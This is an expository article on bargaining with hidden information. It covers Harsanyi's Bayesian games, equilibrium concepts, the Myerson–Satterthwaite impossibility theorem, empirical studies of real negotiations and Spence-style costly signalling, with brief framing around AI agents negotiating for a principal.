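# Bargaining with hidden types: Bayesian games, credible signals and AI negotiators

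## Hidden types and Harsanyi's model

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. One part of it, bargaining under incomplete information, covers negotiations in which the parties keep something relevant to themselves, such as how much they would pay, how long they can wait, or whether they keep their word. Game theory's standard treatment of private knowledge comes from John Harsanyi (1920–2000), a Hungarian-born economist who published it in three parts in 1967 and 1968 and shared the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics with John Nash and Reinhard Selten. According to *John C. Harsanyi* (Arrow, 2001), economists soon applied it to labour negotiations, bank runs, and markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods better than buyers do. It applies equally to negotiations conducted by AI programs.

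Suppose the buyer of a used van would pay at most 10,000 dollars and the seller would accept no less than 4,000. These limits are their reservation prices. A deal creates a surplus of 6,000 dollars, and any price between the limits leaves both better off than no deal, so they bargain over which price to settle on. Harsanyi met this problem as an economics student in Sydney. Interviewed by d'Aspremont and Hammond (2001) in *John C. Harsanyi*, he recalled learning that economists could name the two limits but had no theory of which one the price would end up closer to. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, by Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), sets out Nash's answer, which is that under four reasonable conditions the solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. For the van, that is a price of 7,000 dollars. But calculating it requires knowing both limits,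 which real bargainers hide.

Suppose neither side knows the other's limit, and the seller has to name a price. The best price depends on what she thinks the buyer would pay and on what he thinks she would accept, because a buyer who expects her to come down will hold out. So she needs a view of his view of her. He is in the same position, so she also needs a view of his view of her view of him, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called these first-order, second-order and third-order expectations, and he blamed the endless series for the slow progress of the theory. A first-order expectation is a probability distribution over the other side's possible payoffs, a second-order expectation is a distribution over such distributions, and each higher order adds another layer. The number of expectations also grows quickly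 with the number of parties. In a group of five, each member needs four first-order expectations and sixteen second-order ones.

### Types, a lottery and a common prior

Harsanyi replaced the real situation with a different game that calls for the same choices and that existing theory could handle. He first combined everything a party privately knows that bears on the game into one object, the party's type. The van buyer's type might cover his reservation price, his patience and his reliability, and it includes whatever he has found out about the seller. In Harsanyi's own example, two firms compete on price, and a firm's type covers its costs, its financial resources and its information about its rival. The scheme also covers ignorance about what the other side is able to do. The model treats a buyer who cannot raise 10,000 as one who can pay it but would find it so ruinous that he never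 does.

The next step is a lottery that draws a type for each party before anyone makes an offer. The types are drawn from a probability distribution that all the parties know, called the common prior. Here is an example prior for the van, with invented numbers. Vans in good condition are worth more to both sides, so a high value for the buyer tends to go with a high limit for the seller.

| | Eager seller (accepts 4,000 or more) | Reluctant seller (accepts 8,000 or more) |
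|---|---|---|
| High-value buyer (pays up to 10,000) | 10% | 20% |
| Low-value buyer (pays up to 6,000) | 50% | 20% |

Each party then learns its own type and nothing else, and works out its beliefs about the other from the table. Write b for the buyer's type, s for the seller's and p for the prior. The seller's belief is

p(b | s) = p(b, s) / p(s),

the probability of the two types together divided by the overall probability of her own. An eager seller divides 10% by 60% and believes that the buyer has a high value with probability 17%. A reluctant seller divides 20% by 40% and gets 50%. The two sellers disagree about the buyer, but only because they know different things about the van.

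This also deals with the regress. A high-value buyer can calculate that he faces a reluctant seller, who puts the chance of a high value at 50%, with probability two thirds. With probability one third he faces a seller who puts it at 17%. That is his second-order expectation, and the third-order one follows by the same arithmetic. The table implies every further level, so nobody has to write the regress out. Zamir (2009), in *Bayesian Games*, defines a type as a full description of a player's beliefs, beliefs about others' beliefs, and so on without end. This demands a lot of a buyer, and some later theorists wanted a less demanding model. Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, generalised Harsanyi's types because the standard framework treats people as if they could reason to infinite depth.

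Harsanyi argued that the lottery can stand in for a real sale, even though no lottery takes place in one. His argument assumes what he called the Bayesian hypothesis, that people assign probabilities to whatever they don't know and choose what is best for them on average given those probabilities. Such people treat a personal hunch of 17% the same way as a known frequency of 17%. If the lottery's probabilities match each party's hunches, each party therefore has the same reasons to act as in the real sale. Harsanyi also offered a more realistic picture, in which chance picks the people rather than their attributes, drawing one buyer and one seller from populations of possible buyers and sellers. The prior is then what an outsider would believe if they had all the information the parties share and none that is private to either.

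The argument works only if a single table can produce everybody's beliefs. Zamir calls beliefs consistent when the parties start from the same distribution and differ only because they have different information. Harsanyi knew that some sets of beliefs fail this condition, and other theorists have disputed whether it makes sense to assume it at all. Where it holds, the parties know all the rules of the game, including the lottery, and lack only the result of the draw, much as card players know the deck but not each other's hands. This is a large gain because theorists already knew how to analyse such games.

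UC San Diego lecture notes attribute this breakthrough to US government funding, and Harsanyi did work on Cold War arms control. From 1966 to 1968, according to the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*, he and other prominent game theorists advised the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency through Mathematica, a consulting group in Princeton. The agency faced a bargaining problem with hidden types. In the Geneva disarmament talks, neither superpower knew how many weapons the other held, so neither could tell what the other stood to gain or lose from a treaty, and any proposal might reveal something about the proposer's arsenal. Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns, who also worked under contract to the agency, studied what happens when such players meet repeatedly and learn from each other's moves. The synopsis of their collected papers at the bookseller Blackwell's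 dates the work to 1965–68. But Harsanyi's idea predates his work for the agency. He published an article on bargaining in ignorance of the opponent's utility function in 1962 and presented the first version of the larger theory at Princeton in April 1965. In its acknowledgements he thanks the National Science Foundation and the Ford Foundation, not the agency.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

To solve a game, theorists look for an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. When types are hidden, a strategy must specify an action for every type the player might have turned out to be. An eager seller still needs a plan for being reluctant because the buyer doesn't know which she is, and his best reply depends on what both types would do. *DECS 452 Week 4*, a set of course notes from the Kellogg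 School of Management, describes such a plan as two half-strategies and points out that the whole can be best only if each half is best on its own.

That is the idea of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium: a plan of action for every type of every party, such that no type gains by changing its plan alone. In symbols, let σ(s) be what a seller of type s does and β(b) what a buyer of type b does, and let U be the seller's payoff. The plans are in equilibrium if, for every seller type s and every other action x open to her,

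Σ p(b | s) · U(σ(s), β(b), s, b) ≥ Σ p(b | s) · U(x, β(b), s, b),

where the sums run over the buyer's types, and if the same holds for every type of buyer with the roles reversed. The left side is her average payoff from following the plan, weighted by her beliefs about whom she faces. The right side is her average payoff from doing x instead.

In the van example, the seller names one price, the buyer accepts or rejects it, and the game ends. The buyer's plan is to accept any price up to their limit. An eager seller who asks 6,000 always sells and gains 2,000. If she asks 10,000, she gains 6,000 from a sale, but only 17% of the buyers she faces have a high enough value to accept, so she averages about 1,000. She therefore asks 6,000. A reluctant seller would lose money at 6,000, so she asks 10,000, sells half the time, and averages 1,000. No type of buyer or seller can do better by changing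 only their own plan, so the plans form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

Some silly plans also pass this test. Suppose both types of buyer plan to refuse any price above 5,000. An eager seller then does best by asking 5,000, while a reluctant one asks 10,000 and sells nothing. Nobody gains by changing plans alone, yet the plans depend on a threat that no sensible buyer would carry out. If an eager seller asked 5,500, a low-value buyer would give up a gain of 500 by refusing. The test fails to exclude these plans only because nobody asks 5,500 when everyone follows them. Selten had seen this problem in games without hidden types. Harsanyi said at the Nobel seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded that strategies can fully satisfy Nash's definition and still be irrational, and that Selten devised stricter definitions to exclude them.

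Perfect Bayesian equilibrium applies this stricter standard to games played in stages with hidden types. It has two requirements. Every type's plan must be best at every stage, given what that party believes at that point, including stages that the plan never reaches; this disposes of the empty threat, since a buyer who is offered the van for 5,500 must now accept. And beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. If the buyer makes a move m, and β(m | b) is the probability with which type b makes that move, the seller's new belief is

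μ(b | m) = p(b) · β(m | b) / Σ p(b′) · β(m | b′),

with the sum taken over all the buyer's types b′. (The p here stands for whatever the seller believed just before the move.) The rule fails when no type ever makes the move, because the formula then divides by zero. What a party would conclude from an action that the equilibrium excludes is an off-path belief, and the definition leaves it open. In the first equilibrium above, no seller ever asks 7,000. If the haggling could go on, a buyer who heard that price would have to decide whether it came from an eager seller trying her luck or a reluctant one in a hurry, and the equilibrium plans give him nothing to go on.

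### Reading a signal

A signal is an observable action or message from which the other side may infer a type. The van seller's price is a signal: eager sellers ask 6,000 and reluctant sellers ask 10,000, so the price tells a buyer which type he is dealing with. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types act differently and so reveal themselves. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike and stay hidden. According to Arrow, a player who knows that an action would expose her type may pool by choosing the same action whatever her type is, and whether this concealment helps her depends on the game.

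Most signals fall somewhere between full disclosure and none, and Bayes' rule measures how much they reveal. Take a simpler prior, in which the seller's limit has no bearing on the buyer's and 30% of buyers have a high value. The seller invites the buyer to talk, and he stalls. High-value buyers stall 20% of the time and low-value buyers 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 buyers, 300 have a high value and 60 of those stall; 700 have a low value and 560 of those stall. That makes 620 who stall, of whom 60 have a high value, so the seller's belief falls from 30% to

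0.30 × 0.20 / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.62,

or about 10%. A prompt reply is informative too. Of the 380 buyers who answer at once, 240 have a high value, which is 63%. Had both types stalled equally often, the belief would have stayed at 30%.

The update changes the price an eager seller asks. She does better asking 10,000 than 6,000 if she puts the probability of a high value above one in three, so she asks 6,000 after a stall and 10,000 after a prompt reply. A high-value buyer can therefore save 4,000 by stalling, but the example simply assumed that he does so only 20% of the time. In an equilibrium, each type's stalling rate would have to be its best choice. Unless high-value buyers lose a good deal by waiting, they would stall more often, and the seller would learn less from a stall.

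So far the party with the hidden type has also done the talking. That person or firm, the principal, can instead use an AI agent, which is a language model (a program that reads and produces text) that makes offers, sends messages and accepts deals on the principal's behalf. The principal gives the agent written instructions, such as to buy the van, pay no more than 10,000, close by Friday and keep the limit secret. These instructions describe the principal's type, or at least the part the principal chose to write down, and the agent has them before the first offer. The seller can judge the principal's type only from the agent's messages.

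## Writing a negotiation as a Bayesian game and solving it

To work out what such messages are worth, an analyst first has to write the negotiation as a game. The analyst must decide what a type includes, whether one side's secret affects what the good is worth to the other, how many types to allow, who moves when, and where the prior comes from. A wrong decision produces a neat solution to the wrong game, and each kind of mistake has its own recognizable signs.

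### What the parties are hiding

A type should include anything that would change somebody's behaviour if it became known. For a one-off cash sale, the reservation price is often enough, and using a single number keeps the calculations short. But if the van buyer stalls because he doesn't need a van until next month, a seller whose model contains only reservation prices will mistake his patience for a low reservation price and cut her price unnecessarily. If she makes this mistake regularly, she will notice that buyers who stalled often had plenty of money.

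Types with more dimensions can capture more of a party's private information, but they are much harder to work with. A party bargaining over two assets may have a separate value for each asset and a third for owning both, so its type has three dimensions. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) describes a model with two assets and three-dimensional types as a minimal departure from the classic single-good model.

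The outcome also depends on which information is hidden. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) point out in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* that when both reservation prices are common knowledge and only the parties' patience is hidden, they can trade immediately at any price between the two reservation prices. Hidden reservation prices make agreement harder to reach, and most of the theory is about them.

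The next choice is between private and interdependent values. In the van example, the two sides' values tended to rise and fall together, but each buyer's value was private because he knew exactly the most he would pay. Values are interdependent when the seller knows something that would change the buyer's limit, for instance that the gearbox is failing. The standard "acquiring a company" problem shows how much difference this makes.

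A firm is worth s to its owner, who knows s. The buyer knows only that s is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The firm is worth 1.5s to him because he would run it better, so a sale always creates value. He makes one offer, which the owner accepts or rejects. If he offers 60, the owner accepts only when s is below 60. When the owner accepts, the firm is worth 30 to the owner on average and 45 to the buyer, who has paid 60 and so loses 15 on average. The offer looks good for both sides if the buyer averages over all values of s, which gives 50 for the owner and 75 for himself, but those averages include values at which the owner would refuse to sell.

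Every other positive offer up to 100 also loses money on average, for the same reason. If the buyer offers p, the firms he gets are worth an average of p/2 to their owners and 0.75p to him, so he loses an average of p/4 per purchase. Owners accept with probability p/100, so his average result is −p²/400, and his best offer is zero.

More elaborate haggling doesn't make trade possible. Ausubel and colleagues consider a good worth β times the seller's value, with that value spread evenly as it is here, and show that when β is below 2, the only procedure compatible with both sides' incentives is one with no trade. A buyer who offers enough to tempt the owner of a good firm must pay the same to the owners of all the worse ones, who can pretend theirs are just as good. Buying a firm of type s therefore brings in 1.5s but costs s for the firm itself and, in effect, another s in overpayment to the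 owners of worse firms. A buyer who wrongly treats his value as private will see the mistake in the deals he closes, because on average the firms are worth less than he expected.

A model with two types on each side is simple enough for anyone to check an equilibrium by hand. But real limits can fall anywhere, and some results depend on the gaps between types. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives an example in which the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, all equally likely. The rule "sell at 2 if both agree" completes every worthwhile deal. If every cost from 1 to 4 and every value from 0 to 3 has even a small chance of occurring, however, no rule can complete every worthwhile deal. An analyst who uses few types should add some in between and check whether the conclusion still holds.

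### Who makes the offer, and on what beliefs

The order of moves can decide both who gets the surplus and how much of it is lost. In the van example, now in hundreds of dollars, the eager seller has a cost of 40 and makes one final offer to a buyer who values the van at 100 with probability q and at 60 otherwise. As before, she asks 60 for a certain gain of 20 unless q is above one third. Above that, she does better to ask 100, but she then loses the buyer who values the van at 60, along with the surplus of 20 that a deal with him would have created.

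| Chance that the buyer is worth 100 | Best price | Seller's average gain | Average surplus available | Share of surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 20 | 28 | none |
| 40% | 100 | 24 | 36 | 33% |
| 50% | 100 | 30 | 40 | 25% |
| 80% | 100 | 48 | 52 | 8% |

The loss is largest just above one third, where it reaches 40%. If the buyer makes the final offer, he offers 40 and the seller accepts. No deal fails, but the buyer takes the whole surplus. So an analyst who gets the order of moves wrong can predict the wrong winner even with the right types and prior.

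A single final offer is a fair model of a shop with price tags. Simultaneous sealed offers suit some tenders and are convenient to analyse. Alternating offers are the natural model for most haggling, but no one can solve such games in general. Larsen (2020) notes in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* that theorists have no standard model of alternating offers when both sides hide their values, and that such games have many equilibria, some very inefficient.

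The best source for the prior is a record of past deals with similar people. Without one, the analyst has to rely on judgement. Errors in the prior matter most near a threshold. Suppose the true chance of a high value is 20% and the seller believes it is 40%. She asks 100 and gains 12 on average, when asking 60 would have gained her a certain 20. She loses less from the opposite error. If the true chance is 40% and she believes it is 20%, she asks 60 and gains 20, when asking 100 would have gained her 24 on average.

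The record also has to cover people in the same position as the other party. Larsen studied used cars that went to bargaining only after an auction had failed to reach the seller's secret minimum price. The buyer in these negotiations is the auction's highest bidder, so a prior based on all the bidders would underestimate how much he values the car.

### Splitting the difference

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) presents the best-known solvable game in which both sides hide their limits and those limits can fall anywhere in a range. The buyer writes down a bid and the seller an ask, without seeing each other's figure. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise they don't trade. Let the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c be independent, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

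MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Applications with Incomplete Information* solves the game by guessing the form of the answer and checking that it fits. Suppose the seller's ask is a straight line in her cost, α + γc. If the buyer raises his bid b by a small amount d, he wins extra deals with probability d/γ, each worth v − b to him. He also pays d/2 more on the deals he would have won anyway, which have probability (b − α)/γ. At his best bid the gain and the loss balance:

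v − b = (b − α)/2, so b = 2v/3 + α/3.

The bid is therefore a straight line too. The highest bid the seller can meet is the one from a buyer worth 1, which is 2/3 + α/3. If she raises her ask a, she gets more from each sale and makes fewer of them, and the same balancing gives

a − c = (2/3 + α/3 − a)/2, so a = 2c/3 + 2/9 + α/9.

For the guess to hold, the constant part of this ask must be the α it started from. So α = 2/9 + α/9, which gives α = 1/4. The equilibrium is

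bid = 2v/3 + 1/12, ask = 2c/3 + 1/4.

The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Suppose 1 stands for 10,000 dollars. A buyer who would pay up to 7,000 dollars bids 5,500, and a seller who would accept 5,000 asks 5,833. They don't trade, and so lose a surplus of 2,000 dollars, even though each shaded their figure by the amount that was best on average, given what they knew.

The overall loss is smaller than this example might suggest, because the deals that fail are the ones with little to gain. According to lecture notes from Academia Sinica, the parties trade with probability 9/32 and gain 1/2 on average when they do, so the expected gain is 9/64. If they traded whenever v exceeded c, they would trade half the time and gain 1/3 on average, for an expected gain of 1/6. They therefore achieve about 84% of the possible expected gain.

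This is only one of the game's equilibria. In another, both parties treat some price X as the only possible one. The buyer bids X if his value is at least X and otherwise bids 0, while the seller asks X if her cost is no more than X and otherwise asks 1. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They realise a share 3X(1 − X) of the possible gains, which is 75% when X is 1/2 and only 27% when X is 0.9. The rules of the game don't determine which equilibrium the parties will play.

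### Why no procedure captures every gain

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining rules can save all of the remaining 16%. Their theorem assumes that each party knows its own value, that the two values are independent, and that both parties are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. Each value has positive probability density throughout an interval, and the two intervals overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand whether a deal is worthwhile. Participation is voluntary, so no type expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider puts in money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the good changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

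"No procedure" covers every sequence of offers and messages anyone might invent. The proof can handle them all together by using what economists call the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, we can imagine a broker who asks each party privately for its value, works out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and does it for them. If a party could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained by changing its plan in the original game, which contradicts that game being in equilibrium. So the proof only needs to consider brokers with whom both parties do best by telling the truth.

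Honest reporting also requires expected gains to vary across types in a particular way. A buyer who values the good at v could claim to value it slightly less. For him to report honestly, his expected gain must rise with v at a rate equal to his probability of getting the good. Once the broker has decided which pairs of types trade, every type's expected gain is therefore determined, apart from a flat fee or bonus that is the same for all types of buyer or all types of seller.

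This means that it is enough to study one efficient scheme, and Ausubel and colleagues use a convenient one. Whenever v exceeds c, the buyer pays c and the seller receives v. Neither party's report affects their own price, so neither has a reason to lie, and each gains the full surplus v − c. But the deal creates that surplus only once, so the broker has to supply the other v − c. When values and costs range from 0 to 1, he can't recover any of it by charging fees for taking part, because a buyer with a value of 0 and a seller with a cost of 1 expect to gain nothing and would refuse to pay, and he can't tell them apart from the rest. His average shortfall is 1/6, which equals the entire average gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough. With other overlapping intervals he may be able to collect some fees, but never enough to cover the shortfall.

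The same calculation gives the most surplus that bargaining can achieve without a subsidy. In the uniform case, the deals that go through must have an average surplus of at least 1/2. All the worthwhile deals together average 1/3, so some of those with a small surplus must be dropped. Dropping every deal with a surplus below 1/4 meets the condition with the least loss of surplus, and this is what happens in the straight-line equilibrium of split-the-difference. That equilibrium therefore achieves 84% of the available surplus, which is the most any unsubsidised procedure can achieve.

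Other priors can be worse. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, and barely more than half for some priors. Earlier work had only placed the worst case between 32% and 74%. They also list results for a much cruder rule, in which a coin toss decides who makes a single final offer. That rule always secures at least 37% of the possible gains, but less than 44% for some priors.

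A negotiation that breaks one of the theorem's conditions may escape the loss. For example, the seller with a cost of 40 faces two possible buyers who both value the item at more than 40, so everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile, and a fixed price of 50 would complete it every time. She lost the sale because she had the right to name the price. Ausubel and colleagues add that efficient trade may be possible when the parties' types are correlated, as they are in the van table. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that it is also possible if the parties are risk-averse enough. With m buyers and m sellers in one market, competition shrinks the inefficiency roughly in proportion to 1/m².

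Under the 84% solution, the parties sometimes leave without a deal that both can see is worthwhile. Each offer is a straight-line function of that party's value, so the opened offers reveal both values exactly. With probability 7/32, the surplus is positive but below 1/4, and the rules don't allow a trade. Real negotiators would be inclined to keep talking, and if they expect to do so, their first offers change. The problem then becomes one of bargaining over time, where delay itself can convey information.

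### How people do

Radner and Schotter's *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments on the split-the-difference game. The subjects captured a large part of the possible gains and behaved roughly as the straight-line equilibrium predicts. That is a good result for the theory, given how many equilibria the game has.

The equilibrium prediction holds up less well once people can talk. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), the parties could communicate before submitting their offers, and efficiency rose above the level of any equilibrium, particularly when they met face to face. Pairs used the conversation to agree on a single price that reflected both their values, then both submitted it. *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining with Communication* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, 2003) used a similar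 game and found that parties who could first talk or write to each other realised 98% of the gains. These results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns people who misrepresent their values whenever it benefits them. Many of these subjects evidently told the truth, or something near it, and expected the same in return. It is unclear whether they would do so with a month's salary at stake.

Larsen's used-car study examines professional negotiators, using about 265,000 bargaining sequences between dealers, rental companies and other businesses. He estimated the buyers' values from their auction bids and put bounds on the sellers' values from their responses to the first offer. He then compared the actual deals with two benchmarks: trade whenever the buyer values the car more than the seller does, and the best procedure that the Myerson–Satterthwaite conditions allow.

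The two benchmarks differed by only about 9 to 59 dollars a car, which is the loss that hidden information makes unavoidable. Actual bargaining fell short of the best feasible procedure by 377 to 1,123 dollars for cars from dealers, and by 223 to 834 dollars for cars from large fleets and leasing firms. Altogether the parties lost between 12% and 23% of the possible gains, and in more than half of the failed negotiations the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The theorem therefore explains very little of the waste in this market. Larsen suggests that the parties may be playing a bad equilibrium, that alternating offers may be a poor procedure, or that the theoretical ideal may be too complicated to run.

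There is some evidence that how the talks are conducted matters. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang studied tens of thousands of used-car negotiations mediated by phone and found that high-performing mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than low performers. They did this by bringing the parties to agreement faster, not by pushing people who disagreed to keep going.

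### Do the parties share a prior?

All the equilibria above rest on a prior that both sides know. Ohio State University's lecture slides *Bayesian Games* attribute to Harsanyi the argument that apparent differences in people's priors must come from differences in information that the model has left out, so the modeller should go back to a point before anyone had learned anything. The slides also give three objections. Nobody can prove the claim, so it is a matter of faith. Going back far enough might mean asking what a player believed before having any DNA. It is also controversial whether people with no information ought to assign the same probabilities.

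The economist Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that rationality doesn't require a common prior, since the standard theory of rational choice explains how to update a prior but not which one to start from. In 1998 Faruk Gul challenged Robert Aumann, the assumption's best-known defender, on different grounds. Gul argued that in most real situations there was never an earlier stage at which the parties knew nothing, so it is unclear what a shared prior from that stage could mean or why their present beliefs should fit one. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, also calls the earlier stage a metaphor, though he is content to use it as one. Aumann replied to Gul that the assumption makes sense even if there was never such a stage, because it can be stated as a condition on what the parties believe now.

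With finitely many types, the parties' beliefs fit a common prior exactly when there is no bet that both sides, whatever their types, expect to profit from. Suppose the van seller thinks the van is 80% likely to pass its inspection and the buyer thinks it is 60% likely. Each knows the other's estimate, and neither has any private evidence. The seller could pay the buyer 70 dollars for a ticket worth 100 if the van passes, and each would expect to make 10 dollars, so no common prior can produce those beliefs. Yet people do disagree like this, and two litigants who are both sure of winning may fail to settle for the same reason. An analyst who assumes a common prior would attribute the disagreement to private evidence that neither side has.

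A Bayesian game can keep types without a common prior. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that, under mild technical conditions, one very large set of types can represent every coherent hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs, whether or not the beliefs share a source. But without a common prior, the model predicts less. According to a theorem in Battigalli's slides, if the analyst may give the players any beliefs, including different priors, then every action that survives repeated reasoning about what a rational opponent could do is justified by some Bayesian equilibrium. Equilibrium then rules out only the actions that this reasoning already excludes. The dispute over the common prior therefore matters in practice, because a sharp prediction about a negotiation usually depends a good deal on the prior.

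Robert Wilson complained that the theory relies too heavily on common knowledge. A bid of 2v/3 + 1/12 is right only if values are uniform, both sides know it, and both know that the other knows it. Larsen mentions this as one reason why real bargaining may fall short of the theoretical best. With a fixed price, each party only has to compare the price with their own limit, whatever they believe about the other side. Liu and colleagues cite a result by Hagerty and Rogerson that, for a broad class of rules, all procedures in which these beliefs don't matter amount to fixed prices, possibly chosen at random.

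In the uniform case, a fixed price of 1/2 realises 75% of the gains, against 84% for the best procedure. That seems a modest loss for a method that doesn't require knowing anyone's beliefs, though someone still has to choose the price sensibly. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, a suitable fixed price realises at least half of the possible gains.

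### Solving larger games by computer

Assuming that strategies are straight lines works for a handful of textbook games. For much larger games, analysts use algorithms, and one important family is called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program begins by choosing every available action equally often at every decision point. After each pass through the game, it calculates how much better a player would have done by always choosing a particular action. This difference is the regret for that action, and the program shifts probability towards the actions with the most regret. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of the strategies from all the passes approaches a Nash equilibrium.

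A Nash equilibrium may still contain empty threats, like the van buyer's plan to refuse a good price. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) adapted the method to exclude them in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. Their program keeps a set of beliefs alongside the strategies and measures regret at every decision point as if play had reached it, including points the current strategies never reach. After each pass, it recalculates the beliefs, using Bayes' rule at the points the strategies do reach.

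They proved that this works when one side's gain is the other's loss. In a negotiation, however, both sides lose when a good deal fails, and the evidence for such games is experimental. In about 2,000 generated card games with payoffs of around 10, the most a player could gain by changing a single decision averaged about 0.01.

Konicki and colleagues also tried a bargaining game. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items. Each has private values for the items and a private outside offer to fall back on, and each may reveal whether that offer is high or low. Because the full game is unwieldy, the program solves a small version of it, uses trial and error to train a strong reply to that solution, adds the reply to the small version and solves again. Both the ordinary and the stricter equilibrium guided this search well, and neither was clearly better. The researchers suggest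 this may be because, once the players have revealed their outside offers, little uncertainty remains for them to form beliefs about.

The plans don't determine beliefs at decision points they never reach, so the program ranks the possible histories by plausibility and assigns equal probability to the most plausible ones. The definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium permits this rule but doesn't require it, and a different rule might lead to a different equilibrium. It's therefore worth trying more than one rule when using such a program on a game with signals.

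## Testing whether a costly signal is credible

The van seller who read a stall as a sign of a low limit assumed that high-value buyers would not stall, although each of them could have saved 4,000 dollars by doing so. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a signal can stay credible despite this kind of temptation. He studied hiring, which he compares to buying a lottery ticket because an employer can't see how productive an applicant will be and may not find out for a long time. The employer can see other characteristics. Spence calls the ones applicants can't choose, such as age, "indices", and reserves the word "signal" for those they can acquire at a cost, such as education. Most applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation for telling the truth, just as someone who sells one van every ten years does business too rarely to build one. In Spence's model,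 the cost of the signal takes the place of that reputation.

### Spence's example

In Spence's example, applicants in one group each produce 1 and those in the other each produce 2. The employer pays applicants what he expects them to produce. Getting y units of education costs a low-productivity applicant y and a high-productivity applicant y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. For simplicity, Spence assumes that education doesn't make anyone more productive.

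Suppose the employer believes that applicants with at least y* units of education produce 2 and that everyone else produces 1. Applicants then choose either no education or exactly y*, since any other amount adds cost without raising the wage. A low-productivity applicant gets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, so he chooses none if y* is more than 1. A high-productivity applicant gets 2 − y*/2 with education, which beats 1 if y* is less than 2. If y* is between 1 and 2, only high-productivity applicants get the education, so the employer's hires produce what he expected and he has no reason to change his beliefs. Spence calls such beliefs self-confirming. In the terms used here, this is a separating equilibrium.

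### From the example to a test

The limits of 1 and 2 come from dividing the pay rise by each group's unit cost. Let D be the gain from being believed, and let a unit of the signal cost the weaker type k_L and the stronger type k_H. The weaker type has no reason to imitate if k_L·y is at least D. The stronger type still gains if k_H·y is no more than D. The signal can therefore separate them when

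D/k_L ≤ y ≤ D/k_H.

At either end of the range one of the types is indifferent, so a careful designer would stay a little inside it.

Suppose customers will pay 20,000 dollars for a year's deliveries from a reliable haulage firm and 15,000 from an unreliable one, but can't tell them apart. Either firm can choose to undergo outside audits, and can pass them with enough preparation. Preparing for each audit costs a reliable firm 1,000 dollars, because its records are already in order, and an unreliable firm 2,500. The price difference, D, is 5,000 dollars, so the range runs from two audits to five.

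| Audits that customers require | Unreliable firm's net gain if believed | Reliable firm's net gain if believed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 3 | −2,500 | 2,000 |
| 5 | −7,500 | 0 |
| 6 | −10,000 | −1,000 |

One audit is not evidence of reliability because unreliable firms will take it too. Six audits would be strong evidence, but no firm would go through with them. Even when some amount of a signal would separate the two types, that amount may not be on offer. In Spence's example, education comes only in blocks of one unit or three. One unit is too little to deter the low-productivity group, and three is more than the high-productivity group is willing to get.

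The two types may also have different amounts to gain. If an unreliable firm could cut corners once it had the contract, being believed might be worth 10,000 dollars to it, and customers would have to ask for at least four audits. At 15,000 dollars they would need six, which is more than a reliable firm will accept, so no number of audits would work. In general the range is D_L/k_L to D_H/k_H, where D_L and D_H are the two types' gains from being believed. A signal can therefore work even when it costs both types the same. *Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, gives the example of nestlings begging for food. The noise may attract predators to a full chick as readily as to a hungry one, but the hungry chick gains more from the meal, so it is worth its while to beg for longer.

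Before doing any of these sums, the analyst has to work out which types want to pass for which others. This is obvious in hiring. In haggling over a price, buyers want to pass for the one who would pay least, so the "stronger" type of van buyer is the one with a limit of 6,000 dollars. If no type wants to pass for another, a signal can be credible even if it costs nothing.

A signal can also fail because the buyer it would identify has no reason to pay for it. In the van sale, suppose the eager seller names a final price, and the buyer can first spend money on something that shows his limit is low. A high-value buyer would gain 4,000 dollars from being taken for a low-value one. But a real low-value buyer gains nothing from being believed, because the seller then asks 6,000, which is all the van is worth to him. He won't pay to prove his type, so no signal of this kind can separate the two.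 Now suppose the seller splits the surplus with whichever buyer she thinks she has, asking 5,000 from a low-value buyer and 7,000 from a high-value one. A low-value buyer gains 1,000 if she believes him, since he would walk away from 7,000. A high-value buyer who fools her saves 2,000. A signal can now separate them, provided it costs the high-value buyer at least twice as much as it costs the low-value one.

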